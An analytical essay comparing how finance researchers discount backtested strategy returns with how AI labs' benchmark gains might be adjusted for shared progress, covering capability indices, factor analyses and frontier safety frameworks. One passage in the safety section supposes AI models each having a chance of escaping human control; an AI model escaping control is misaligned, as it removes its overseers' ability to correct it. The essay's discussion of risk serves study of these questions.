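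That position did change. The average strategy was about 0.5 points ahead of its peers in the year before launch and 0.8 behind in the year after, a decline of 1.3 points. These are ordinary returns, so they aren't directly comparable with the 3.1-point drop in rescaled returns. By the rough conversion used earlier, that drop would be about 1.6 ordinary points. Depending on how accurate that conversion is, between roughly 40% and 80% of the average decline was specific to the strategies. Liu's account allows for much less decline of this kind.

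The regressions tell the same story about individual strategies. When Liu regresses decay on the backtested return, the coefficient is −0.896 for raw returns, −0.372 relative to peers and −0.377 relative to the index. Liu credits the common factor with the difference between the raw figure and the other two. However, the peer-relative coefficient is itself the difference between a live part and a backtest part. The live part is 0.034, as in the table, so the backtest part must be 0.406:

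0.034 − 0.406 = −0.372

Strategies with backtests 10 points better led their peers by 4.1 points more before launch, but by only 0.3 points more afterwards. This extra lead shrank by more than 90%, while the corresponding advantage in raw returns shrank by about 86%. A good period for the whole style can't explain the lost lead over peers, but overfitting or ordinary luck could.

Luck alone would produce much of the pattern in Liu's raw regression, which has a slope of −0.896 and an R² of 0.494. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* (Chong, Wang and Stinear, 2023) discusses a well-known demonstration with two sets of unrelated numbers. If one set is the starting values and the other the final values, a regression of the change on the starting value has a slope of −1 and a correlation of about −0.71, or an R² of 0.5.

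Critics of stroke research treated such results as spurious. Chong and colleagues reply that predicting the change and predicting the final value are the same relationship in two notations, and that only errors of measurement distort it. The same holds for Liu's figures: a coefficient of −0.896 for decay and one of 0.137 for live returns convey a single fact, that last year's differences mostly fail to persist. (The two should differ by exactly 1. They are slightly further apart, probably because Liu trims extreme values of the backtested return when it serves as a predictor but not when it forms part of the decay.)

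Measurement error matters a lot here. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes trials in which blood-pressure drugs seemed to work best in patients with the highest initial readings, but the pattern disappeared under a suitable analysis. Some of those readings had been high by chance and would have come down anyway. One-year returns are much noisier than blood-pressure readings, and a strategy with an unusually good final year will usually do worse the next year, even if its designer tested only one rule.

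Liu accepts that some of the decay is mechanical and estimates how much by reshuffling blocks of each strategy's returns. In a simplified regression, the average slope was −0.80 in the real data and between −0.70 and −0.74 in the reshuffled data, depending on block length. The difference is statistically clear, but chance alone would produce about nine-tenths of the slope.

The same mechanism affects a model that Liu trained on older launches to predict which newer strategies would fail. Among strategies designed to seek returns, the model could distinguish a strategy in the quarter with the worst decay from one outside it 81% of the time. For strategies that went on to lose money, its success rate was 48%, slightly worse than chance. Decay is easier to predict because a high backtested return is an input to the model and also lowers the outcome. Of the 10% of strategies that the model rated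 most likely to lose money, 35% did, compared with 49% of the whole test group.

### Launches after good and bad years

Liu's main explanation for the decline is that institutions launch strategies after their style has performed well. To test this, Liu takes the peers' average return in the year before each launch, subtracts the peers' long-run average, and sorts the strategies by the difference into five equal groups, from coldest (lowest) to hottest (highest).

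Strategies launched in the coldest conditions improved by about 0.8 points on average, while those in the two hottest groups declined by 3.5 to 4.5 points. Liu describes a steady gradient from cold to hot, but the overall average makes that unlikely. For all five groups to average a decline of 3.1 points, the second- and third-coldest must have declined by about 4 points on average, roughly as much as the hottest. The coldest fifth therefore differs from the rest, but there is little evidence that launching in hot conditions is worse than launching in lukewarm ones.

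The margins of error around each group are already wide, and they are calculated as if every strategy were independent. But strategies of the same style launched within the same few months experienced the same conditions. With only seven styles and most launches within six years, there are few independent hot and cold spells.

Regressions that hold the backtested return constant show no clear effect of pre-launch conditions on raw decay. The twelve-month coefficient is −0.087, with a standard error of 0.132. A regression on peer-relative decay gives a highly significant coefficient of +0.716. Decay is negative when a strategy deteriorates, so the positive coefficient means that strategies launched in hot conditions tended to deteriorate less relative to their peers. Liu considers this regression more informative because its coefficient is highly significant, but reads it as evidence that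 these strategies deteriorate more.

The coefficient of +0.716 is not evidence for the timing explanation, because the result is largely built into the definitions. Suppose two strategies each returned 10% in the year before launch, while the peers of the first returned 12% and the peers of the second 4%. After launch, both strategies exactly match their peers. The first has gone from two points behind its peers to level, a peer-relative decay of +2, and the second from six points ahead to level, a decay of −6. The first strategy looks eight points better, which is exactly the difference between the two peer returns before launch. The coefficient would be +1, even though pre-launch conditions had no effect on either strategy's live return.

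Another test counts against it. For each strategy, Liu compared the return over the six months before launch with six-month returns measured at random points in the preceding three years. The returns just before launch were slightly lower. Liu concludes that institutions don't launch strategies at their individual peaks, but may still launch them at the peaks of their styles. But the test uses each strategy's total return, which a boom in its style would also have raised, so the test could have missed only a boom that lasted most of the three years.

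Yet the average return fell from about 5% in the six months before launch to about 0.5% in the six months after. Returns held up throughout the backtest, without peaking at the end, and then dropped at launch, as would be expected if designers had chosen rules that fitted the past. The strategies launched in many different years, so the drop is hard to attribute to any single change in the markets.

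The evidence for crowding is no stronger. Liu measures crowding by the number of strategies launched in the same style and year, which ranged from 1 to 105, because the amounts invested are unknown. Strategies from crowded years decayed no more than others. In the six-month results, the backtested return predicted the live return better in crowded years, which Liu interprets as a short-lived loss of capacity. But a strategy that loses its returns to competitors should become less like its backtest, so this result is also the opposite of what Liu's interpretation implies.

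### The discount rule

From these results Liu derives a formula that investors could use to mark down a backtest:

expected live return = 0.137 × backtested return − 5 × z

Both returns are rescaled and cover one year. The variable z is the number of standard deviations by which the style's return in the year before launch exceeded its long-run average. Liu's example is a currency carry strategy that returned 12% in the last year of its backtest and launched when z was 1.5. The formula gives 1.64 − 7.5, or −5.86%. An investor who followed the common practice of halving backtested returns would have expected 6%.

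Liu chose a slope of 5 to reproduce the spread of about four points between the coldest and hottest fifths of launches, but 5 is too large. In a normal distribution, the lowest fifth averages 1.4 standard deviations below the mean and the highest fifth 1.4 above, so the two groups are 2.8 standard deviations apart. At 5 points per standard deviation, the formula implies a spread of 14 points. A spread of four points requires a slope of 4/2.8, or about 1.4.

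| Points deducted per standard deviation | Implied spread, coldest to hottest fifth | Expected live return in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (Liu's rule) | 14 points | −5.9% |
| 1.4 | 4 points | −0.5% |
| 0 | None | +1.6% |

The averages in Liu's chart imply a spread of 4.3 to 5.3 points and an expected return between −0.7% and −1.2%.

Even the slope of 1.4 is probably too steep, because the four-point spread measures decay, while the formula predicts live returns. Strategies launched in hot conditions will tend to have higher backtested returns, and the formula already takes 86% off those, so deducting the full spread as well counts some of the decline twice. In the regressions that hold the backtest constant, conditions have almost no effect on raw decay, which would justify the last row of the table. But those regressions compare only launches of the same style and year, so they may miss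 the effect of larger swings between years.

The formula also lacks a constant. At the sample's average backtested return of 4.1% and with z at zero, it predicts a live return of 0.6%, but the actual average was 1.0%. Adding the missing 0.4 points and using a slope between 0 and 1.4 would give the carry strategy an expected return of about 0% to 2%. An investor would still be right to disregard most of the 12%, but has no reason to expect a loss of nearly 6%.

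## Which premises of the finance argument hold for AI

Investors discount a backtest when its returns seem to come from conditions that every similar strategy enjoyed. It is tempting to discount an AI lab's benchmark gain for the same reason, since rival labs usually gained too. The finance argument depends on five premises:

1. A common influence moves the results of the whole group.
2. The members of the group respond to it about equally.
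3. The influence is temporary, so results that depend on it will fall back.
4. A later period measures the same thing in the same units.
5. The strategy or model under review does not affect its peers.

AI scores share a strong common influence, but it isn't temporary, because a model keeps the abilities it gained from methods that all labs use. Subtracting the shared trend can therefore correct how much credit a lab receives, but it gives no reason to think the score was too high. The remaining premises hold only in part, which limits how precisely credit can be assigned.

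### A common influence on scores

The evidence for a common influence is at least as good in AI as in finance. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 configurations, each a model at one effort setting, that Artificial Analysis scored on the same twelve benchmarks. Configurations that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor, roughly general ability, accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Release date explained about half of the differences in that factor.

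After controlling for developer and training computation, Mertens and colleagues found that later models still scored higher. The improvement matched the effect of a 7.5-fold increase in computation. Newer models' higher scores therefore do not seem to come only from their larger size or from the strongest labs having released most recently.

After Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark, the general factor still accounted for 59.6% of the shared variation, though how much that share fell is very uncertain. Models released at about the same time still differ in general ability, and a lab could take credit for some of that difference.

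### Unequal responses

Subtracting the peer average in full assumes that every lab responds equally to the common influence. That is doubtful on a single benchmark, because labs emphasise different skills. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) rates models by how far they lean towards reasoning (positive) or coding (negative). Google's models averaged +5.5 and OpenAI's +3.1, while DeepSeek's moved from +11.2 (V2.5) to −4.7 (V3.2). Over those releases, DeepSeek's progress would tend to look faster than its rivals' on a coding benchmark and slower on a reasoning benchmark.

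The type of task also matters. According to *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which includes historical scores, models have often improved rapidly on short, well-specified programming tasks, while several broader engineering tasks remain much harder. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces both problems.

In finance, researchers can instead estimate each strategy's loading. Liu did so as a check, using a median of 5,396 trading days per strategy, and found a similar effect of launch conditions. AI labs release far too few models for that. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* included five models each from Google and OpenAI, and one each from Alibaba and Meta.

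More releases would not be enough to estimate a lab's loading either, as long as the shared trend stays steady. We can estimate how strongly a strategy follows a market index because the index rises and falls. Suppose the trend adds 0.5 logits every half-year and one lab always gains 0.65. The lab might have a loading of 1.3 and no advance of its own, or a loading of 1 and an own advance of 0.15. Both fit the data equally well until the trend's pace changes. If it slowed to 0.2 logits, the lab would gain 0.26 in the first case and 0.35 in the second.

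The distinction matters less in AI. An investor can get a loading of 1.3 by borrowing money, so the investor deserves no credit for it. But if a lab regularly improves 30% more than its rivals over the same period, whether through skill or spending, it is reasonable to count the extra as the lab's own advance.

### Shared progress does not reverse

When its high-yielding currencies fall, a currency carry strategy can lose more than the extra interest it earns. Its rules stay the same, but the conditions that made them profitable disappear. Liu's evidence that strategies fall back after unusually good conditions is weak, but this is at least one way they could.

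Investors who crowd into a strategy can use up its profits, but AI has no equivalent mechanism. If every lab adopts a published training method that improves its models' mathematics, the method changes each model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and these remain in place after release. The model will be able to solve the same problems next year, however many rivals use the method. A lab may modify or withdraw a model, but similar progress at other labs is no reason to expect that.

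Northfield, the imaginary lab whose score rose from 60% to 78%, gained 0.08 logits less than its typical rival, so its own advance was negative. A customer can still expect the model to solve about 78% of such tasks if the score was accurate. Zhu also notes that the part of the scores that follows release date "contains real progress".

Shared progress can let rivals catch up with a lab. That would reduce what the lab can charge, but its model would still do the same work for the customer.

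### Inflated scores and misplaced credit

A score is inflated if the model would do worse on fresh tasks of the same kind under the same conditions. Credit is misplaced if people attribute to one lab an improvement that its rivals also made. Either can happen without the other:

| | Lab gained more than its peers | Lab gained as much as its peers |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate score** | The lab made a real advance of its own | The improvement is real, but not specific to the lab |
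| **Inflated score** | The lead may shrink or vanish on fresh tasks | The peers' scores may be inflated too |

In the last case, a comparison with peers can conceal the problem. If every lab trained on leaked test questions, all their scores would rise together, and subtracting the shared trend would remove this inflation along with the real progress. Inflation is also the only part of a shared rise that could reverse, as soon as someone changed the questions.

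Many leading models score in the high 80s on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says it is unclear whether their abilities have converged or their developers have optimised for the same target. Scores on tests that labs have less reason to prepare for might show which explanation is right, but more peer scores on MMLU could not.

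Ho and colleagues tried a version of this by estimating models' capabilities twice, once from benchmarks on which at least one of eight major labs had published a result and once from benchmarks on which none had. If labs were preparing for the tests they publicise, the first estimate should be higher. The estimates differed by about two months of progress, which was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against widespread, severe inflation, but it does not rule out a moderate amount. Labs might also prepare for tests whose results they never publish, which would raise both estimates.

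### Flows and levels

A financial return measures what a strategy earned over a period, starting from zero each time. A benchmark score includes everything the lab's earlier models could already do. The equivalent of a return is therefore the gain in score from one model to the next, and a fair comparison is between one lab's gain and other labs' gains over the same period.

Comparing score levels can give the opposite answer from comparing gains. Suppose a lab's score rises from 75% to 85% in a year while its peers' average rises from 62% to 80%. The lab is still ahead, but only because it started ahead, since it gained 0.64 logits that year and its peers gained 0.90.

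Unlike financial returns, benchmark scores also have a ceiling. Converting scores to logits helps, but no formula can recover progress on tasks harder than any in the test.

Luck also affects AI gains differently from financial returns. If a lucky test run adds 0.1 logits to a model's score, it raises the current gain by 0.1 and lowers the next gain by the same amount. A poor gain after a large one may reflect this reversal rather than a decline in ability.

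### Substitutes for the live period

An investment strategy follows the same rules after launch as in its backtest, and investors measure its return in the same units. AI labs, by contrast, often change how they measure their models. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) examined three model families and found that once a family scored highly on a benchmark, its developer used that benchmark less often or not at all for later models. Even when the benchmark stays the same, test conditions may differ, such as how much text the model can take in at once.

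Three kinds of evidence can partly replace the live period:

| Evidence | What it shares with a live period | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent scores | Someone other than the seller measures the result | The questions are often the same ones the developer had |
| New questions | The developer could not have fitted the model to them | They may be easier or harder than the old ones |
| Results in use | The work and its consequences are real | Users, tasks and measures of success vary |

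Independent testers can run every model with the same setup, but repeating the same questions can't expose a model that has memorised them.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes an experiment in which Recht and colleagues recreated the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The models kept their ranking on the new images, but their accuracy scores changed. This favours comparisons between models over claims about exact scores. The paper accepts such rankings as reliable for models trained on the same data, but rival labs train on different data.

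A model's results in actual use are the closest equivalent to an investment strategy's returns with real money, but they are hard to compare. If a law firm drafts contracts faster with a new model, part of the gain may come from staff getting better at using AI. Zhu's data include four benchmarks that imitate paid work under controlled conditions. A simple average of a model's other benchmark scores predicted 77% of the variation in scores on these four, so they add some information, but ordinary tests capture much of what they measure. Zhu leaves open whether any of the scores predict performance on real professional tasks.

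A better check would combine these approaches by having an outside tester run the old and new models of a lab and its rivals on fresh tasks at the same time. Zhu points out that a leaderboard can't even compare an older and a newer model at the same time under identical conditions.

### Labs that move their own baseline

One strategy has little effect on the average of a peer group as large as most of Liu's, but banks that launched many strategies in the same favourable conditions could still distort it. This is one reason Liu also used outside market indices.

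A leading AI lab can have a large effect on its few rivals. Suppose Northfield invents a training method that adds 0.3 logits to its score, and publishes it. Rivals copy the method and gain 0.2 logits before the comparison ends. Peer adjustment subtracts the rivals' gain and leaves Northfield with only 0.1, although its invention produced the full 0.3. Leaving Northfield's score out of the average doesn't fix this, because the invention has already raised the other scores.

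A lab that copies a method can benefit from the same error. If it adopts the method before other rivals do, it will beat the peer average and appear to have made an advance of its own. An outside index would help, but any general measure of AI progress depends heavily on models from the same few labs. A lab's own advance therefore measures how far it pulled ahead, which may differ greatly from how much it contributed.

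### Comparing labs

The finance method transfers best to choosing between labs. A buyer comparing two models released in the same week doesn't need to subtract the shared trend, because it affects both. Zhu recommends comparing models within one release window, since a ranking of models released months apart largely follows their release dates.

Adjusting for shared progress is useful when the models were released at different times and the decision depends on how good future models will be. Suppose a company wants one AI supplier for three years. Lab A's September model scores higher than Lab B's March model, but only by about as much as the whole field gained in those six months. Lab B's next model will probably close the gap. The company might still choose Lab A if it needs the better model immediately, but it shouldn't pay extra because it expects Lab A to stay ahead.

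This reasoning requires a shared trend and labs that respond to it in roughly similar ways. It holds even if Lab A's model doesn't get worse. Predicting which lab will lead in three years would also require evidence that a lab's own advances persist. Hunter and colleagues found some persistence among mutual funds, but that doesn't establish it for AI labs.

### Judging danger

Adjusting for shared progress is the wrong approach for judging how dangerous a model is. The potential harm from a model that can help people break into computer systems depends on what it can do, regardless of which lab developed the methods behind it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) accordingly focuses on capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without further safeguards.

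Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that the model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). This evidence and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face were among the reasons OpenAI temporarily slowed the scaling of its models. If every rival had made the same progress, OpenAI would have deserved less credit for Astra, but the model would have been just as close to the threshold.

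A baseline that rises with the field can hide growing danger. If each year's models give would-be attackers more help, and all labs advance at the same rate, no model will look dangerous compared with its peers. A fixed baseline avoids this. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses one threshold if it lets a well-funded team develop a new chemical or biological weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist. Anthropic compares this team with one that has, for example, only the best AI models of 2023. It also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own models add little to them.

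A serious argument supports comparing a model's risks with those of rivals. If a competitor already offers an equally capable model without safeguards, strict safeguards on a second model may prevent little harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements in that situation. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

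In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly. Williams and colleagues agree that measuring added risk is often sensible, but they doubt that a second poorly protected model usually adds so little risk. Criminals may not know about the first model, find it hard to use, or benefit from combining the two. Accidents such as bad medical advice increase with the number of users. If each of two models independently had a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance of at least one escaping would be almost 2%.

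Repeated comparisons can also lower the baseline. If one company relaxes its safeguards because the added risk is small, the next company measures itself against the weaker standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that such comparisons could let companies weaken standards collectively. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a choice between judging added risk and using a standard set at a fixed point in time. Only the fixed standard is certain to show a rise in risk that all companies share.

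A lab's position relative to its rivals still matters when it decides how to respond to danger. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 partly because it believed some costly precautions made sense only if other companies matched them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower its existing protections. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must now approve the risk report if the size of other companies' risks is a major factor in a decision to proceed.

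The policy is stricter if Anthropic is clearly ahead. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

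## Measuring the trend that AI models share

Subtracting the shared trend from a lab's gain requires an estimate of that trend, but people often confuse two patterns in benchmark data. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and scores rise over time at every lab. Only the rise over time corresponds to the common factor in finance, which moves many strategies' returns in the same months. The correlation between benchmarks is more like the tendency of fund managers who pick shares well to pick bonds well too.

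### One ability or one trend

Suppose three labs each release one model in 2025 and another in 2026:

| Lab | Maths, 2025 | Coding, 2025 | Maths, 2026 | Coding, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 80% | 60% |

Every lab gained 40 points on each test, so there is a strong shared trend. But there is no general ability, because within each year the models that are better at maths are worse at coding, with a correlation of −1 between the two scores. Pooling all six models would give a correlation of +0.71, but only because the newer models beat the older ones on both tests.

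Conversely, if many labs released models on the same day and the best one led on every test, the data would show a general ability but contain no information about a trend.

Real benchmark scores are strongly correlated. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation (which compares only the order of the models) of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. But Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with results from many years tend to show higher correlations, because models released far apart will rank similarly on almost any test. The shared trend therefore accounts for some of the 0.73 correlation, as in the example.

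### How a capability index works

A trend over several years is hard to see on a single benchmark, because early models score near zero on hard tests and recent ones score near 100% on easy tests. Ho and colleagues therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method uses the S-curve introduced earlier, score = σ(α(C − D)). A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D scores 50%. The slope α is high if the tasks are about equally hard, since a small increase in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

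The formula lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

1. An old model takes only the easy test and scores 73%. The logit of 73% is about 1, so its capability is 1.
2. A middle model takes both tests. It scores 88% on the easy one, which has a logit of 2, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on the hard one, which has a logit of −1, so the hard test's difficulty must be 3.
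3. A new model takes only the hard test and scores 73%. Its capability is one unit above that test's difficulty, or 4.

The new model is three units above the old one, and only the middle model links them. If the middle model's score on the hard test was inflated, the estimate for the new model would be wrong too.

Ho and colleagues had scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 possible combinations of model and benchmark, or about a fifth. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. No set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fits all the scores exactly, so a computer searches for the values that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

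The scores alone don't fix the scale, because the predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense language puzzles, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between models are meaningful, so an index of 150 doesn't mean that a model is 15% better than one at 130.

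The calculation does not use release dates or lab names, so it does not assume that models improve over time. In the original study, the leading models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When the researchers repeated the calculation 100 times, leaving out a random subset of the benchmarks each time, the median was 0.54, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64.

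Because the index uses one average score per benchmark, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Epoch AI also recalculates all the values together whenever new results arrive, so a model's index can change even if nobody has retested the model. Anyone who measures a lab's gain should therefore take the old and new models' values from the same edition.

### The rise across labs

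The table shows the highest index that each of six labs had reached by the end of July in two consecutive years, based on Epoch AI's data.

| Lab | July 2025 | July 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 143.0 | 162.5 | 19.5 |
| OpenAI | 147.5 | 161.7 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek | 142.0 | 154.4 | 12.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 145.8 | 154.6 | 8.8 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 153.6 | 8.8 |
| xAI | 146.9 | 153.9 | 7.0 |

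A lab's best result to date can't fall, so it means little that none of the gains is negative. The size of the gains is more informative. Even the smallest is 7 points, while the 90% intervals for most of these models extend two or three points either side of the estimate. All six labs made substantial progress in the same year, as we would expect if they shared a trend. The largest gain was nearly three times the smallest, so labs can differ a lot even with a shared trend.

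### What the second component separates

Using an index means assuming that one number describes a model well enough. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines that assumption with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.

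The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it was close to a plain average. The second was only just larger than expected from random data, but its weights formed a recognisable pattern. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer, doing simulated office work and playing the factory-building game Factorio, and low if they were good at understanding video, visual physics puzzles and the hardest mathematics.

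This component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Specialisation like this, or like DeepSeek's shift from reasoning towards coding, can distort a comparison of gains on a single benchmark. Ho and colleagues found similar differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than expected from its overall capability, while several Claude models did worse than expected at working out where a photograph was taken.

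The first component isn't evidence of a single ability, though. The analysis pools models from different dates, so a trend over time alone could produce a large first component, as in the example of the three labs. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which may make the data look more regular than they are.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one dimension captures so much. Models may have a deep underlying ability, and improving it may make them better at everything. Or the skills may be separate, and labs may work on all of them because customers want them all. The labs' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries fits the second explanation somewhat better. Either would produce a shared trend, which one can subtract without knowing which explanation is right. But if the second is right, the trend on any one skill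 depends on labs continuing to invest in it, so it is less safe to assume that progress in coding will bring progress in video.

### Removing release date

Zhu tried to separate general ability from the trend by studying 96 configurations. On July 6, 2026, 421 configurations had scores on most of the twelve benchmarks, and these 96 had scores on all of them.

For each benchmark, Zhu fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and kept the residuals, the amounts by which configurations scored above or below the line. Zhu then ran the same factor analysis on the original scores and on the residuals. The general factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common would collapse if the factor were only a trend over time, and would stay the same if the factor were unrelated to time.

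The fall from 74.5% to 59.6% mentioned earlier is 14.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +32.7. The data are therefore compatible with no drop and with one twice as large. Zhu had decided in advance that a drop of at least 15 points would support the hypothesis, and reports that the result missed this threshold.

Release date still explains about half of the variance in the general factor, whether the trend is fitted with an S-curve (R² = 0.505) or a straight line (R² = 0.477).

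The 14.9-point drop in the general factor's share does not measure the trend's contribution to scores, because the share is a ratio and removing the trend also shrinks the total. Zhu's analysis extracts three factors, whose sizes (the sums of their squared loadings) are 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32. The first, the general factor, makes up 74.5% of the total. If release date accounted for half of the first factor and none of the others, removing it would leave sizes of 3.90, 2.34 and 0.32, and the first factor's share would be 59%. This rough calculation ignores the fact that Zhu estimated the factors again after the adjustment, but a drop of about 15 points is consistent with a trend that makes up half of the general factor.

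### Why the unit of analysis matters

The size of the drop depends on what counts as one observation:

| Observations | Number | Drop in the first factor's share |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 96 | 14.9 points |
| Base models, one configuration each | 89 | 24.1 points |
| Models with known training computation | 58 | 16.5 points |

Two effort settings of the same model have different scores but the same release date, so date can't explain the difference. Including several settings per model therefore adds variation in general ability that the adjustment doesn't remove. One row per model makes more sense for measuring a trend across labs, because running a model at a higher effort setting isn't new progress.

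But this can hardly explain the whole difference. The 89 base models are the 96 configurations minus seven duplicates, and removing those duplicates also raised the first factor's share before any adjustment from 74.5% to 90.2%. Because that share changes by about 16 points when 7% of the data are removed, it is a poor basis for a precise correction.

Other results also suggest that the statistic is fragile. When Zhu removed both training computation and release date from the scores of the 58 models, the drop shrank from 16.5 to 9.3 points. This must come from how the ratio behaves, because two predictors together always account for at least as much of the variation in each benchmark as one of them alone. Zhu suggests instead that the two predictors split the variation they share, since later models are also larger. The first factor also predicted scores poorly on the four benchmarks that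 imitate paid work, explaining 11% of the variation, compared with 77% for the plain average. An average, or an index such as the ECI, is a safer way to track the trend.

Zhu's regression also pools all labs. If the strongest labs released their models later than the others, the estimated effect of date would include some of their advantage. The table of index values avoids this problem by following the same labs over time, and Mertens and colleagues avoided it by controlling for the developer.

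### Removing model size

Zhu adapted the method from an earlier study of smaller, openly available models. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) removed the effect of model size (the number of parameters) rather than release date, using data on 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Zhu could not adjust for size because the leading labs now mostly keep their parameter counts secret.

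Kearns fitted an S-curve of score against size for each task and compared the residuals. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue, which measures the variation along the main common direction, fell from 11.70 to 9.34. Size therefore explains part of the agreement between tasks, but models that are good for their size at one task still tend to be good for their size at others.

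The thesis goes further, arguing that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size. In a standard factor analysis, one dominant factor explained 72% of the shared variation and correlated with size (R² = 0.474). In Kearns's own model, which includes size and converts the scores to logits, the largest factor explained only 41%. But when Kearns kept the logit conversion and left out size, the largest factor still explained 41%, so the dominant factor was broken up by the conversion rather than the adjustment for size.

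Model size is also a poor substitute for release date. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, has an index of 136.8 in Epoch AI's data. Meta's LLaMA-65B, from February 2023, has about three times as many parameters but an index of 109.7. Adjusting for size would leave all of that progress in the scores, while adjusting for release date would remove much of it. Subtracting the progress that labs share requires adjusting for release date, because better training methods and data are a large part of that progress.

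### Real progress and release windows

Shared progress is real, so removing the effect of release date doesn't correct an error in the scores. Suppose a model from January solves 50% of a set of tasks, a model from December solves 70%, and the trend line passes through both. Both residuals are zero, although the December model can do many things that the January model can't. A residual therefore measures how unusual a model was for its time, not what it can do.

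A lab can move the trend line, just as it can move a peer average. If it makes a large advance and releases several models late in the period, it pulls up the end of the line, and the adjustment removes some of that advance from the lab's own gain.

Comparing models from a single release window, as Zhu recommends, avoids both problems because the trend cancels out. In July 2026, xAI released Grok 4.5 on the 8th, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on the 9th and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the 24th. In Epoch AI's data, their indices are 153.9, 161.1 and 161.6. OpenAI's seven-point lead over xAI can't come from a difference in timing, and the two models' 90% intervals don't overlap. Anthropic's half-point lead over OpenAI is well within the uncertainty.

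The window must be narrower when the trend is faster. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, they would gain 0.6 points in the fifteen days between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, about as much as the gap between those two models' scores. In three months they would gain 3.5 points, more than the margin of error for many models, so a three-month window would need an adjustment.

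A narrow window may contain only two or three leading models, and it shows only how labs compare at one moment. Measuring a lab's gain relative to its peers therefore requires two windows, one at the start of the period and one at the end.

### Whether a point is always worth the same

The analysis so far assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the index. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also says that relative changes in the slope show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

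The objection is that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but can't show by how much. Any scale with equal steps gets them from an assumption. Suppose one replaces every model's capability C with a new number, K = e^C, and changes the formula to match:

score = σ(α(ln K − D))

This formula predicts the same scores as the first one for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could show which scale is correct. If a lab's models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 in successive years on the first scale, its progress is steady, but the same models are at 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the second scale, where its progress accelerates sharply.

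A preference for simpler formulas doesn't settle which one to use, because two simple formulas fit the data about equally well. Ho and colleagues also fitted a version in which the score rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and then stops. Its R² was 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve. If a lab's models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on one benchmark over four years, each step is about one unit on the S-curve, but the steps on the straight line are 23, 15 and 7 points, so the lab appears to be slowing down. Gains in logits depend on the same choice, so they are a sensible convention near the ceiling but don't measure equal amounts of progress.

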